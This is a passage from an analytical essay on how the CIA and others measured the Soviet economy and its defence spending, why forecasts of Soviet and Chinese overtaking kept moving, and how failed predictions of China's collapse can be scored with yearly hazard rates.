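To make these matches, CIA analysts consulted American companies and bought Soviet goods for American manufacturers of similar products to appraise. In 1966 they lowered their estimates of the Soviet economy's relative size, mainly because they had marked down the quality of Soviet durable goods and the productivity of Soviet workers in health and education. In 1979, with a wider sample of goods, they put Soviet GNP in 1976 at 60 percent of the American level. Noren admits that some of the adjustments for quality were fairly arbitrary.

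The CIA's 1984 figure of 55 percent was a mean for 1983, and its analysts described it as an upper bound. They had made no adjustment for differences in the quality of machinery beyond those that the original matches captured, and no allowance for the convenience, variety and availability of goods in American shops. They also could not fully adjust for the better qualifications of American doctors and teachers. All three problems made the Soviet economy look larger. The main omission that made it look smaller was the "second economy" of private and often illegal trade, which the CIA's estimates only partly covered. The 55 percent figure was much easier to repeat without the words "at most", so the qualification tended to get lost.

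By the late 1980s, estimates of Soviet income per head ranged from 12 to 57 percent of the American level. Harrison, who collected them, calls the disagreement somewhat discreditable to his profession. The CIA's estimate, for 1989 in dollars, was the highest. Goskomstat, the Soviet statistical office, put the figure at 55 percent. The lowest estimate came from the Soviet economist Belkin, who also produced one twice as high. Robert Summers and Alan Heston's widely used international income data put Soviet income at 50 percent of the American level for 1985 in one edition and 30 percent for the same year in a later one.

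Harrison attributes only a small part of this spread to technical matters such as dates, currencies and conversion rates. He thinks most of it came from economists applying different discounts for quality, variety and availability, which they defended with personal experience and anecdotes that nobody could check. That seems right for the dollar estimates, which differ widely among themselves. But the CIA's ruble figure for 1989 was 34 percent, so changing the currency alone moved one agency's estimate by 23 points, about half the whole range.

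In 1989 the CIA checked its estimate of Soviet GNP without using ruble prices. Analysts took a statistical model that linked income to physical indicators in other countries and applied it to the Soviet Union. The model gave a GNP of $5,360 a head for 1980, while their usual method gave $5,600. The close match supports the arithmetic, but it's weak evidence about quality, since a model built on quantities may miss bad workmanship as easily as the price comparison did. The paper reporting the check described the Soviet economy as similar in many respects to a developing country's, closer to Mexico's or Brazil's than to the West's.

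### The Gerschenkron effect

The gap between dollar and ruble comparisons is nearly always in the same direction, and comparing one country with its own past shows why. In 1951 the economist Alexander Gerschenkron measured the growth of American machinery output between 1899 and 1939 twice, using 1899 prices and then 1939 prices. Output grew 7.1 percent a year in 1899 prices, from an index of 100 to 1,542, but only 1.7 percent a year in 1939 prices, from 100 to 198.

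Both calculations covered the same machines. Over those forty years, the machines that fell most in price were generally the ones whose sales grew most. Growth in output looks enormous at 1899 prices because each of these machines is counted at its original high price. They add little at 1939 prices because they had become cheap by then.

The Gerschenkron effect also appears in comparisons between countries. Dikhanov (1999), in *A Critique of CIA Estimates of Soviet Performance from the Gerschenkron Perspective*, defines it as the rule that, for any pair of countries or years, one's output relative to the other's is higher at the other's prices than at its own. People buy more of what is cheap where they live, so each country's output contains many goods that are expensive elsewhere. The Soviet economy therefore looks larger relative to America's when both are valued in dollars, and the American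 economy looks larger when both are valued in rubles.

Dikhanov, a World Bank economist, argued that the choice of base year for prices could distort comparisons with the Soviet Union more than hidden military spending, false reporting or even differences in quality. He illustrated this with American figures, which were not suspected of being falsified. Between 1959 and 1987, spending on business equipment grew by 26.1 percent a year at 1959 prices and by 4.7 percent at 1987 prices. In manufacturing as a whole, moving the base year from 1977 to 1987 cut the growth rate from 4.7 percent a year to 1.6 percent.

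Official Soviet statistics put industrial growth between 1913 and 1950 at 7.2 percent a year, while the CIA estimated 3.7 percent. Dikhanov was surprised that the two figures were so close, because Soviet statisticians were using 1926/27 prices. Hidden inflation explains some of the excess, but an honest statistician using such old prices would also have reported fast growth.

He also objected to how analysts updated the ratio between the sizes of the two economies. They used a Soviet growth rate measured at Soviet prices and an American growth rate measured at American prices. He argued that the choice of prices can change a growth rate so much that the two series are not compatible unless analysts value both countries' output at the same set of prices in every year.

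Dikhanov found that, on a like-for-like basis, the CIA had rated the Soviet economy higher relative to the American one than the Soviet government's own statisticians had. Goskomstat put Soviet GNP in 1987 at 58 percent of American GNP, measured at American prices. Dikhanov converted this to a geometric mean of the results at Soviet and American prices, using a comparison between the Soviet Union and Austria in which the ruble-based result was 0.617 times the one in Austrian schillings. The square root of 0.617 is 0.785, which lowers the 58 percent to about 45.5 percent. The CIA's figure for that year was 53 percent.

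Goskomstat's comparisons of Soviet and American output are also inconsistent with its growth figures. It put Soviet output at 58 percent of American output in 1960 and 64 percent in 1987. The CIA's ratio also rose by a tenth, from 48 to 53 percent. But the official growth rates imply that Soviet output quadrupled over the period, while American output grew by a factor of roughly 2.5. Starting from 58 percent, that growth would have brought Soviet output above 90 percent of the American level. Old prices, hidden inflation or both could explain the contradiction.

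In 1990 the Soviet Union joined the International Comparison Project, a United Nations effort that prices similar goods in many countries. The project put Soviet output per head at 31.6 percent of the American level, while the CIA's figure for that year was 42.5 percent. Part of this gap comes from a change in method, because the project's statisticians marked down the productivity of service workers in 1990 but not in 1985. When Dikhanov linked the countries through the 1985 results and carried them forward, he got 35 percent. On these figures the CIA overstated Soviet income per head by between a fifth and a third, a serious error but much smaller than the threefold exaggeration that Senator Moynihan alleged.

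### The defence revision of 1976

The CIA's estimates of Soviet military spending caused more trouble than its estimates of GNP, again because of confusion between a price and a quantity. In May 1976 the agency announced that Soviet defence spending in 1975 had been 55 to 60 billion rubles in 1970 prices, up from its estimate of 34 billion a year earlier. The estimated share of Soviet GNP going to defence rose from less than 8 percent to between 11 and 13 percent, depending on whether analysts used the American definition of defence or the broader Soviet one.

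About 90 percent of the increase in the CIA's estimate of Soviet military spending came from new information on ruble prices and costs. The agency had not overlooked almost half of the Soviet military, as the increase seemed to suggest. Suppose analysts know that Soviet factories built 1,000 tanks and think each cost 100,000 rubles, then learn that each cost 170,000. Their estimate of spending rises by 70 percent, but the army still has 1,000 tanks. The cost of building those tanks in America doesn't change either, which is why the CIA's dollar estimates barely moved.

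The revision did show that Soviet arms factories were less efficient than analysts had believed and that the military was a heavier burden on the economy. This could be alarming, because it meant Soviet leaders were willing to sacrifice more for their forces, or it could equally be a sign of weakness, because the larger sacrifice bought no more weapons. Noren says that the CIA's papers explained this at the time. Even so, the revision caused dismay in the administration and Congress, and a Pentagon official told an advisory panel of growing distrust in the figures. Confidence in the figures fell just as better satellites and other sensors were improving the counts of Soviet forces.

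The dollar figures had their own bias. According to the CIA's *A Dollar Comparison of Soviet and US Defense Activities, 1965-1975*, reproducing the Soviet programmes of 1975 in America would have cost about $114 billion, while comparable American programmes cost $80 billion. The Soviet Union paid its conscripts very little, but a dollar comparison values each of them at something like an American soldier's pay, so an army with many men and little equipment looks expensive. Later calculations for 1973 to 1987 put Soviet defence spending 21 percent above American spending in dollars and 7 percent above it in rubles. The ruble figure is less certain because nobody had Soviet prices for American weapons, so analysts had to estimate them indirectly.

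### Gross and net power

Even an accurate total may be a poor guide to a country's power. Tellis (2000) pointed out in *Measuring national power in the postindustrial age* that some aggregate indicators rated the Soviet Union and Iraq as fairly significant powers. Iraq then lost a war within weeks in 1991, and the Soviet Union broke up at the end of that year.

In a 2018 article, *The Power of Nations*, the American political scientist Michael Beckley argued that GDP and military budgets overstate the power of poor, populous countries. These are gross measures, which count everything a country produces or buys without deducting what it must spend on feeding, policing and protecting its own people. A poor country with a huge population can have a large GDP and very little to spare. China's economy, for example, was several times the size of Britain's when Britain defeated it in the First Opium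 War of 1839–42. Beckley proposed a rough net measure, GDP multiplied by GDP per head, and argued that it predicted the outcomes of wars and disputes between great powers better than gross measures did. By this measure, America's lead over China was much larger than most people assumed.

The Soviet record gives some support to Beckley's critics. The CIA estimated that Soviet GNP in 1976 was 60 percent of the American level. The Soviet Union had nearly a fifth more people, so its GNP per head was about 51 percent of the American level, and its score on Beckley's measure was 0.60 × 0.51, or about 31 percent of the American score. Yet the CIA put Soviet spending on defence and space that year at 136 percent of American spending. A government that can hold down consumption, as the Soviet one did at about a third of the American level per head, can field far larger forces than its net resources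 suggest. Beckley could reply that the Soviet Union lost the Cold War, partly because of what those forces cost. The net measure seems better suited to predicting who can sustain a long contest, but it is a bad guide to how much a determined government can put into one field for a decade or two.

Beckley's measure also has the index-number problem. In 2024 China's GDP was roughly 65 percent of America's at the market exchange rate and roughly 130 percent at purchasing power parity (PPP), a conversion rate based on what each currency buys. China has a little over four times as many people, so its score is about 10 percent of America's at the market rate and about 41 percent at PPP. The twofold difference in GDP becomes a fourfold difference in the score because GDP enters the formula twice. Lind (2024), in *Back to Bipolarity*, disagrees with Beckley, arguing that China's rise has transformed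 the balance of power and the world again has two leading powers.

The better conversion rate depends on the purpose. A Chinese company that buys foreign chips or machine tools pays the world price, so the market rate shows what it can afford. PPP is the better guide to what the country can do with its own engineers, builders and electricity.

An analyst comparing two economies should publish the result as a range, using both countries' prices, and explain what each end measures. Any discount for quality should appear separately so that readers can dispute it. When an estimate of a rival's effort rises, the analyst should say whether the rival has more of something or is only paying more for it. Analysts should take the same care with H100-equivalents, the unit they use to add up different AI chips.

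## Projecting growth and the year of overtaking

Forecasters can calculate when a smaller economy will overtake a larger one from their relative size and growth rates. American officials worried about that date in the 1950s, when the Soviet economy was growing about twice as fast as their own. In November 1959, Allen Dulles told a congressional subcommittee that the CIA expected Soviet GNP to grow by 6 percent a year through 1965 (Dulles 1959, *Statement by Allen W. Dulles*). He projected that if America matched its best post-war growth of 3.5 to 4 percent, Soviet GNP would rise from 45 percent of the American level to about 55 percent by 1970.

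Soviet industry worried Dulles more. It was about 40 percent as large as American industry, and he thought it would keep growing by 8 or 9 percent a year. At that rate, it would reach about 60 percent of the American level by 1970 if American industry grew by 4.5 percent a year, and more than 80 percent if American industry grew by only 2 percent.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had boasted that his country would overtake America by about 1970, which Dulles called wishful thinking. Soviet farm output had risen by 7 percent a year since 1953, but Dulles attributed that to recovery from Stalin's neglect and at least two years of unusually good weather, and he expected only about 2.5 percent a year until 1965. He was less careful about industry. The Soviet plan for 1959–65 called for an 80 percent rise in industrial output, or 8.8 percent a year, and his forecast was close to that target.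 He thought past experience justified taking such plans seriously. Noren records that the Soviet Union fell well short of this one.

Some economists told the same subcommittee to expect a slowdown. Time reported that Morris Bornstein, who had directed the CIA's comparison of the two economies for 1955, argued that the Soviet Union had grown fast by putting idle labour, land and technology to work. He said it now had the harder task of using them more efficiently.

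Politicians repeated the warning without its conditions. The distribution list for the CIA's *Director's Statement to Joint Economic Committee of Congress* (1959) includes the office of Senator John F. Kennedy. In the first presidential debate of 1960, Kennedy put Soviet output at 44 percent of America's and said, without giving dates, that he did not want to see it reach 60, 75 or 90 percent. Trachtenberg, in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War*, thinks the issue may have decided the election.

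A 1970 CIA estimate put Soviet GNP at 48 percent of American GNP in 1961 and only 51 percent in 1969. Dulles's forecast of 55 percent was about four points too high, a modest error for a forecast made eleven years ahead. He was roughly right about American growth and overestimated Soviet growth by less than a point.

### The arithmetic of overtaking

Dulles forecast the size of a gap in a given year. Forecasting the year in which the gap will close is much harder, as the formula shows:

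years until overtaking = ln(1/*r*) ÷ (*g*ᵣ − *g*ₕ)

Here *r* is the rival's size as a fraction of the home economy's, *g*ᵣ and *g*ₕ are the rival's and the home economy's growth rates, written as decimals, and ln is the natural logarithm. For a rival at 45 percent of the home economy's size, ln(1/0.45) is about 0.80. If the rival grows 4 percentage points a year faster, it catches up in 0.80 ÷ 0.04 = 20 years.

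| Rival's starting size | Years if 4 points faster | Years if 2 points faster | Years if 1 point faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 percent | 33 | 65 | 131 |
| 45 percent | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| 53 percent | 16 | 32 | 63 |

If the rival grows no faster than the home economy, it never catches up. The top and bottom rows start from the CIA's results for 1955 at ruble and dollar prices. Even if the rival's growth rate stays 4 points higher, the choice of prices can double the time it takes to catch up.

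The projected date is unreliable because the formula divides by the difference between two uncertain growth rates. That difference is usually small, so a modest error in either rate can change it by a large proportion. An error of up to one percentage point in either rate can turn an estimate of 20 years into anything from 16 to 27, and an estimate of 40 years into anything from 27 to 80.

Soviet growth exceeded American growth by 3.1 percentage points a year in 1951–60, by 0.7 in 1961–65 and by 2.4 in 1966–70, according to the CIA's *A Comparison of the US and Soviet Economies* (1973). An analyst who started with a Soviet economy half the size of America's and extended each gap would have expected the Soviet Union to catch up in 22, 99 and 29 years, respectively. After 1975 the American economy was growing faster, so the same method no longer gave a catch-up date.

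The formula also assumes that the rival's growth advantage lasts. Suppose a rival at 45 percent of the leader's size starts with a 4-point growth advantage that shrinks by a tenth every year. The rival then levels off at about 67 percent of the leader's size. It would catch up only if its advantage shrank by less than about 5 percent a year.

### Samuelson's receding date

For about two decades, Paul Samuelson's economics textbook, the best known of the period, included forecasts of when the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. In the 1961 edition, he put Soviet GNP at about half of American GNP and forecast that it would move ahead between 1984 and 1997. Even the lowest Soviet growth rate in the chart behind the forecast was higher than the highest American rate (Cafe Hayek, 2006), so his range of dates left out the possibility that the Soviet Union would never catch up.

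The 1967 edition of Samuelson's textbook moved the projected date of Soviet overtaking to between 1977 and 1995, according to 4liberty.eu. By 1980 the range was 2002 to 2012. Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010) notes that Samuelson never acknowledged the earlier misses, beyond some remarks about bad weather.

Samuelson could have caught the error by comparing his own editions. The overtaking dates in his 1961 edition imply that Soviet growth would exceed American growth by 1.9 to 2.9 percentage points a year. At that pace, Soviet GNP would have risen from 50 percent of American GNP to between 73 and 89 percent by 1980. But Levy and Peart (2011), in *Soviet growth and American textbooks*, found that the textbooks kept the ratio constant for two decades while reporting that the Soviet economy was growing faster. Campbell McConnell's rival textbook put Soviet GNP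 at half the American level in both 1963 and 1990, although it reported faster Soviet growth through at least ten editions.

Levy and Peart doubt that political sympathy explains this, because Lorie Tarshis and Robert Heilbroner, who were further left than Samuelson and McConnell, avoided the mistake in their textbooks. They blame a simple model that Samuelson and McConnell relied on, in which every country uses its resources efficiently and chooses only how to divide them between consumption and investment, so a country that invests more must grow faster. The economist Bryan Caplan replies in Bet On It's *Why Were American Econ Textbooks So Pro-Soviet?* that their sample contains no strongly right-wing authors, so it can't rule out ideology. He may be right about the sample, but the model would have misled an author of any politics, because it leaves out how much extra output each ruble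 of investment produces.

### Why Soviet growth slowed

Economists study that question with growth accounting, which divides the growth of output among its sources:

output growth = capital share × capital growth + labour share × labour growth + productivity growth

The capital share is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1 percent, and the labour share is the equivalent for labour. Noren's illustration uses 0.25 for capital and 0.75 for labour. The last term is total factor productivity.

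If capital grows by 8 percent a year, labour by 1.2 percent and productivity by 2.8 percent, output grows by 2.0 + 0.9 + 2.8 = 5.7 percent. If productivity growth falls to 0.6 percent while capital and labour keep growing as before, output grows by only 3.5 percent. Soviet productivity growth fell by roughly this much, from 2.8 to 0.6 percent, over the post-war decades, while the figures for capital and labour are round numbers.

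To make up the missing 2.2 points by investing more, a government would have to raise capital growth from 8 percent a year to nearly 17 percent, because each extra point of capital growth adds only a quarter of a point to output growth.

Even 8 percent capital growth becomes harder to maintain. When capital grows faster than output, a country must spend a rising share of its output replacing worn-out machines and buildings. If its capital is worth two years of output and 4 percent of it wears out annually, the country must invest 24 percent of its output to make capital grow by 8 percent. Once its capital is worth three years of output, it must invest 36 percent. If output grows at 3.5 percent a year, capital would go from two to three years of output in about ten years.

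Simon, in *On the Soviet-American Macroeconomic Competition*, cites work by the economists William Easterly and Stanley Fischer showing that Soviet investment more than doubled as a share of output between 1950 and 1987, while growth fell.

CIA analysts had seen the problem early. In a 1964 study of Soviet industry, they suggested that productivity growth had dropped because the recovery from the war was over, defence was taking scarce scientists and engineers, and slower investment had raised the average age of machinery. In 1970 another CIA paper dropped the assumption of a fixed capital share and allowed new machines to add less output as each worker had more of them. On that basis, the returns to Soviet investment were "strongly diminishing", and investing more would not keep growth at its current rate.

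Analysts who hold the capital share fixed attribute the whole shortfall to weak productivity growth, while those who let it fall attribute part of the shortfall to diminishing returns. Economists inside and outside the CIA never agreed on which method suited the Soviet economy, but under either one, Soviet planners could not fix the problem by building more factories.

### What the CIA projected

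The CIA's most successful long-range projection, made in 1954, used this kind of accounting when few Western economists did. The analysts projected labour, capital and farmland separately, then added a small yearly gain in efficiency based on past trends. Actual growth to 1975 stayed within their range of 4.2 to 5.2 percent a year. For the upper end, they assumed that the government would hold back consumption to invest more.

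Dulles's projection of 6 percent, made five years later, was above that range. The Soviet economy had boomed in between, partly because of a farm recovery that Dulles himself expected to end, and the boom made the earlier, better forecast look too cautious.

From the mid-1970s, the CIA's projections were too high at first but came down quickly. In 1977 its analysts thought Soviet GNP might grow by as much as 4 percent a year through 1980, but warned that slower growth was likely. The agency later put the actual rate at 1.9 percent. In 1979 a model with fifteen sectors projected 2.5 percent for 1981–85, and by 1982 the agency expected less than 2 percent for the decade. Its final estimate for 1980–85 was 1.8 percent, while Khanin's was 0.6 percent.

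The analysts also used the 1979 model to test a series of policies that Soviet leaders might adopt, and none changed the projection much. They concluded, correctly, that the leadership could not stop the slowdown with its usual methods. This finding was at least as useful as the growth rate.

### Does fast growth always fade?

The lesson seems to be that a fast-growing rival will slow down. *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2014) tests how general this is by comparing the growth of income per head in up to 142 countries from one decade to the next. Growth in the 1990s explained less than 6 percent of the variation in growth between countries in the 2000s. Statisticians call this pattern regression to the mean, in which extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones because whatever made them extreme rarely lasts.

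In the simplest version of their equation, a country's predicted growth is 2.3 percent plus about a fifth of its growth in the previous decade. China grew by 9.7 percent a year per head in the 2000s, so the equation gives 4.3 percent. The version for twenty-year forecasts, which also accounted for each country's income, gave 3.9 percent a year for 2013–33.

The method also explains why extending a trend sometimes works well. Extending Denmark's 1890–1916 growth rate for another 94 years would have predicted its income per head in 2010 to within about 1 percent. But Denmark had been growing at 1.9 percent a year, close to the long-run average of about 2 percent, so a forecaster who expected average growth would have made a similar prediction.

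Japan's growth was far above the average. In 1970 the American futurist Herman Kahn thought the Japanese economy might match or pass America's by about 2000. Pritchett and Summers recall that at the end of the 1980s many people still expected Japan to outcompete everyone. Japanese growth collapsed in the early 1990s, and in 2000 the economy was about half the size of America's at market exchange rates.

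China is a harder test because official figures may overstate its growth. They show income per head growing by about 5.6 percent a year from 2014 to 2023. The version of the equation that forecasts ten years ahead had predicted 5.0 percent, which is fairly close. If officials exaggerated growth throughout that period by as much as tax records suggest they did up to 2016, the true rate was nearer 4 percent and the prediction was too high.

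The prediction of 3.9 percent over twenty years looks too low on official figures. For it to be right, growth per head would have to average only about 2.2 percent from 2024 to 2033. The World Bank estimated that the economy grew by 4.9 percent in 2024 and forecast 4.5 percent for 2025, according to The National's *Asian countries set to propel world economy to double in size* (2024). But the prediction had a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so even an average of 5 percent would be well within the range Pritchett and Summers thought plausible.

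Forecasters who mostly extended the trend did better over five years than over longer periods. In October 2013 the International Monetary Fund projected that China would grow 6.5 percent a year per head in 2014–18, and official figures later showed about 6.4. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a club of mostly rich countries, had projected 6.6 percent a year for 2011–30. To reach that average, China would need to grow about 9 percent a year for the rest of the decade.

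Some forecasters expected too sharp a slowdown. In 2012 Michael Pettis, an economist in Beijing, predicted that China's growth would barely exceed 3 percent over the decade. Official growth averaged 7.2 percent in the 2010s, according to a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation. The commentary also criticises Pritchett and Summers for applying a worldwide average to a country that still had far less capital per head than Singapore or Japan and so had more room to catch up. This criticism is only partly fair, because their equation accounts for a country's income. In their latest ten-year regression, which starts from 2001, this added about 1.5 percentage points to China's predicted growth, although for most of the earlier period poorer countries had not grown faster than richer ones.

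### The moving date for China

Forecasts of when China's economy will pass America's have moved at least as much as Samuelson's dates did. Goldman Sachs first put the year in the early 2040s, and a few years later, according to a column in the NZ Herald, brought it forward to around 2025. In 2022 its economists moved it back to around 2035, according to Ji's *China GDP to surpass US around 2035*. Yet Goldman Sachs' *The global economy in 2075* reports that China had slightly outperformed the bank's 2011 projections.

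The Centre for Economics and Business Research (Cebr), a London consultancy, revises its forecast of when China's economy will overtake that of the US almost every year. The dates in the table come from Cebr's own summaries, China Banking News, DW's *Chinese economy to overtake US by 2028* (2020), Rapp and O'Keefe's *This chart shows how China will soar past the U.S* (2022), and Commersant's *The richest country in the world by 2038 revealed*.

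| Year of Cebr's forecast | Year China's economy passes America's |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 2028 |
| 2014 | 2025 |
| 2017 | 2032 |
| 2019 | 2033 |
| 2020 | 2028 |
| 2021 | 2030 |
| 2023 | 2037 |
| 2024 | not by 2039 |
| 2025 | 2045 |

In 2014, Cebr forecast that China's economy would overtake America's in eleven years. In 2025, it forecast that this would take another twenty. Some of the revisions had little to do with how either economy was performing. Cebr brought the date forward by three years in 2014 mainly because China had changed how it measured services, which added an amount the size of Malaysia's economy to its GDP. The latest date is earlier than the previous edition implied, but Cebr's *World Economic League Table* attributes this mainly to a gloomier view of America.

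In its 2020 forecast, Cebr expected China to grow by 5.7 percent a year in 2021–25 and America by 1.9 percent in 2022–24 (World Economic Forum, 2021). China grew slightly more slowly, and America grew by about 2.7 percent. These errors alone would have delayed the projected overtaking by little more than a year.

Prices and exchange rates caused larger forecasting errors. These forecasts compare the two economies in dollars at the market exchange rate, so the ratio also changes when prices rise faster in one country or the yuan gains or loses value. Goldman's economists, writing on VoxEU, put China's GDP at close to 80 percent of America's in 2022, and by 2024 it was roughly 65 percent. The ratio fell even though China's output had grown faster than America's in every year since 2021, because American prices had risen much faster than Chinese ones and the yuan had fallen against the dollar.

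Small changes in these assumptions have large effects over fifteen years. In its 2023 edition, Cebr projected that China's GDP would be slightly larger than America's in 2038, at $48.8 trillion to $47.8 trillion. A year later it projected that China's would be much smaller in 2039, at $44.8 trillion to $53.5 trillion, according to loveMONEY's *The economic superpowers of the future, revealed*.

China's economy has been larger than America's since 2017 at purchasing power parity, as Cebr (2023) acknowledges, but by market exchange rates it is still decades from overtaking. In 2015 the Economist Intelligence Unit, a forecasting company, predicted that China would move ahead at market exchange rates in 2026 (Future Timeline, *China to lead the world's economy by 2026*, 2015). It is now 2026, and FocusEconomics puts American GDP at $32.1 trillion and China's at roughly two-thirds of that. Starting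 from 65 percent of American GDP, China would need 22 years to catch up if its economy grew 2 percentage points a year faster, and 43 years if it grew 1 point faster.

Forecasters should project a range for a rival's relative size in a stated year and avoid naming the year of overtaking. They can rely on the recent trend for about five years, but beyond that they should expect exceptional growth to move much of the way towards the world average. They should forecast their own country's growth with the same care, because it affects the gap just as much.

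## Forecasts of collapse in China and the Soviet Union

Anyone who calculates when one economy will overtake another assumes that both will keep working much as they do now. Forecasters of collapse reject that assumption. They have been predicting a collapse in China for twenty-five years, and it has not happened. The CIA's analysts of the Soviet economy made the opposite mistake. They measured its decline fairly well, but seven years before the country dissolved they still thought a political break was unlikely.

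### Gordon Chang's deadlines

Gordon Chang had lived and worked in China for almost twenty years, most recently as a lawyer in Shanghai, when he wrote *The Coming Collapse of China*. His argument centred on the World Trade Organization (WTO), which China joined in December 2001. He argued that membership would let in foreign goods and force inefficient state firms to cut jobs. *China and the WTO* (2002), a review in Issues & Studies, reports that he expected this to set off a political crisis that would end the regime. When China Brief, a newsletter on Chinese politics, printed *Chang's Reply* in a debate about the book, its editors gave his deadline as five or ten years.

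The weaknesses he described were real. Patrick Tyler of The New York Times, in a review quoted in Wikipedia's article on *The Coming Collapse of China*, agreed that many state industries were virtually bankrupt and that the banks had huge unrecognised bad debts. State firms laid off more than 20 million workers between 1998 and 2003. But Chinese exports more than quadrupled between 2001 and 2007, and export factories hired millions of people.

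In December 2011 Chang admitted in Foreign Policy magazine that the party had outlasted his deadline, but said he was off by only a year. The party would fall in 2012, he wrote, adding "Bet on it". The National's *Don't write off China's ruling party just yet* later quoted that line against him. Chang explained that Beijing had changed the conditions his forecast depended on by evading many of its WTO obligations, protecting its home market while it increased exports. His new forecast relied on different causes, including an ageing workforce and a worse climate for trade, and it also failed.

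Chang began his book with a line from Leon Trotsky, "Revolution is impossible until it is inevitable." If that is true, a country's calm is no evidence against a forecast of revolution. But nobody could know the date in advance either, and Chang twice predicted when China would collapse.

### An endgame without a date

David Shambaugh, a professor at George Washington University, was harder to dismiss. In January 2015 researchers at a university run by China's own foreign ministry had named him the second most influential China expert in the United States, according to The New York Times (2015). Two months later Shambaugh (2015), in *The Coming Chinese Crackup*, gave five signs that communist rule had entered its final phase:

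- In a survey of 393 rich Chinese, 64 percent were emigrating or planning to.
- Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, had intensified political repression.
- Party loyalists were only going through the motions. In the bookshop of the party's top training school, a clerk told Shambaugh that they gave Xi's pamphlets away.
- Corruption ran through the party, the army and society.
- Powerful interests were blocking the economic reforms that Xi had announced in 2013.

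All five are signs of strain, but a regime can live with strain for decades. Shambaugh took repression as proof of insecurity, but North Korea's regime is among the most repressive in the world, and he noted that it was the only one that had ruled longer than China's.

He wrote that nobody could predict when the collapse would come. Early in the essay he declared that the endgame had begun, but at the end he wrote that it would "really have begun" when propaganda officials and security police grew lax or began to sympathise with dissidents. The later statement is more useful because outsiders could watch for those changes, and they have seen little sign of them since. Other China specialists were mostly sceptical of the essay, according to the Lowy Institute.

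### Hard landings

In the 2010s, many forecasters predicted that China would have a financial crisis or a "hard landing" (a sudden drop in growth instead of a gradual slowdown), without predicting the fall of the Communist Party. Economists never agreed how large a drop would count as a hard landing.

In January 2010 the American investor Jim Chanos compared Chinese property to the recent crash in Dubai, "times 1,000, or worse". The economist Nouriel Roubini wrote in 2011 that China had invested too much and would suffer a hard landing, most likely after 2013. In January 2016 the investor George Soros called a hard landing practically unavoidable and said he was already observing it. The same month Kyle Bass, a Texan fund manager who expected huge losses at Chinese banks, said that the yuan could fall by as much as 40 percent within about three years, and he bet his investors' money on its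 decline.

| Forecast | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang, 2001 | Fall of the regime | 2006 to 2011 | Party still in power |
| Chanos, 2010 | Property crash | None | Slump began in 2021 |
| Roubini, 2011 | Hard landing | After 2013 | Official growth of about 7 percent in 2014 and 2015 |
| Chang, 2011 | Fall of the regime | 2012 | Party still in power |
| Shambaugh, 2015 | Fall of the regime | None | Party still in power |
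| Soros, 2016 | Hard landing | Already under way | Official growth of nearly 7 percent in 2016 and 2017 |
| Bass, 2016 | Bank losses and a currency crash | About 2019 | Yuan fell by about 6 percent at most |

China's official growth figures were probably too high, but the economy did not collapse. Subtracting the 1.8-point overstatement estimated from tax records still leaves growth of about 5 percent.

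The financial warnings had better evidence than the political ones. In 2018 Sally Chen and Joong Shik Kang of the International Monetary Fund examined 43 cases in which credit had grown about as fast as in China. Only five had escaped both a financial crisis and a major slowdown. China fits that base rate, since its official growth fell from more than 10 percent in 2010 to about 5 percent in 2024. Chanos was right that China was building too many homes, but he was eleven years early. Sales of new homes fell by more than 40 percent between 2021 and 2024. The population started shrinking in 2022, which will reduce the demand for homes and the supply of workers for decades.

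### Why bad debts did not bring down the state

Chang's forecast depended on four steps happening in sequence. Imports had to ruin state firms, the firms' unpaid loans had to break the banks, the banking crisis had to cause mass unrest, and the unrest had to defeat the party. If each step had a 70 percent chance of happening once the one before it had happened, all four would have a 24 percent chance (0.7⁴ = 0.24). A forecast can therefore be unlikely even when each step looks likely, and adding a deadline lowers the odds further.

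Bad loans did not cause a banking crisis in China because the state owned the largest banks. Banks usually collapse when depositors and lenders pull their money out. Chinese savers had little reason to withdraw their money from state-owned banks, and few other places to put it because the government made it hard to move money abroad. In 1999 the government had four new state companies buy 1.4 trillion yuan of bad loans from the banks at face value, equal to about 15 percent of that year's GDP. By 2011 the economy had grown more than fivefold in yuan, so the same sum was about 3 percent of GDP.

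Savers covered much of the losses by accepting low interest on their deposits, which left them with less to spend. The state thus turned a possible crisis into slower growth. Michael Pettis had long argued that China faced this kind of slow adjustment rather than a collapse, though his forecast of 3 percent growth was too low.

The government could also change course. When money poured out of the country in 2015 and 2016, it spent heavily from its foreign reserves to support the yuan and tightened controls on moving money abroad, and Bass's bet failed. In 2020 it limited borrowing by property developers, which helped start the slump that Chanos had expected. By then the state was letting developers fail while protecting the banks. Evergrande, one of the largest developers, defaulted in 2021 without a general run on the banks.

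China could still have a crisis. A government can absorb losses only while it can borrow, print money and command its officials, and each rescue leaves it less able to absorb the next. A forecaster who predicts a breakdown has to estimate how much more the government can absorb, which Chang never did.

### What twenty-five years of survival prove

Chang's record can be scored with a yearly hazard, the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not already happened. With a constant hazard *h*, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. A forecaster who is about 90 percent sure that a regime will fall within ten years assumes a hazard of about 20 percent, because 0.8¹⁰ is about 0.11.

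| Yearly hazard | Chance of surviving 10 years | Chance of surviving 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 11 percent | 0.4 percent |
| 3 percent | 74 percent | 47 percent |
| 1 percent | 90 percent | 78 percent |
| 0 | 100 percent | 100 percent |

China's Communist Party has survived for twenty-five years since Chang's book came out in 2001. Surviving that long was about 120 times as likely if the party's annual risk of losing power was 3 percent than if it was 20 percent. A reader who in 2001 thought 20 percent was ten times as plausible as 3 percent should now think 3 percent is about twelve times as plausible as 20 percent.

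The party's survival is much weaker evidence that it is safe. Survival was only about twice as likely with no risk of collapse as with a 3 percent annual risk, so it does little to distinguish between the two. A 3 percent annual risk is also serious, because it implied a 53 percent chance that the party would fall by 2026.

A plausible starting estimate is that a ruling-party regime has a 3 percent chance of falling in a given year. About one in twenty authoritarian regimes has fallen in an average year since 1946, according to lists compiled by the political scientist Barbara Geddes and her colleagues, and regimes built around a ruling party fell less often.

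The same arithmetic shows that Shambaugh ran little risk of being proved wrong soon. Suppose "final phase" meant an even chance of collapse within ten years, or a yearly hazard of about 7 percent. The party would still have had a 47 percent chance of surviving the eleven years since his essay, compared with 72 percent at a 3 percent hazard. Its survival so far therefore favours the lower hazard by only 1.5 to 1, and it would take decades of survival to refute him.

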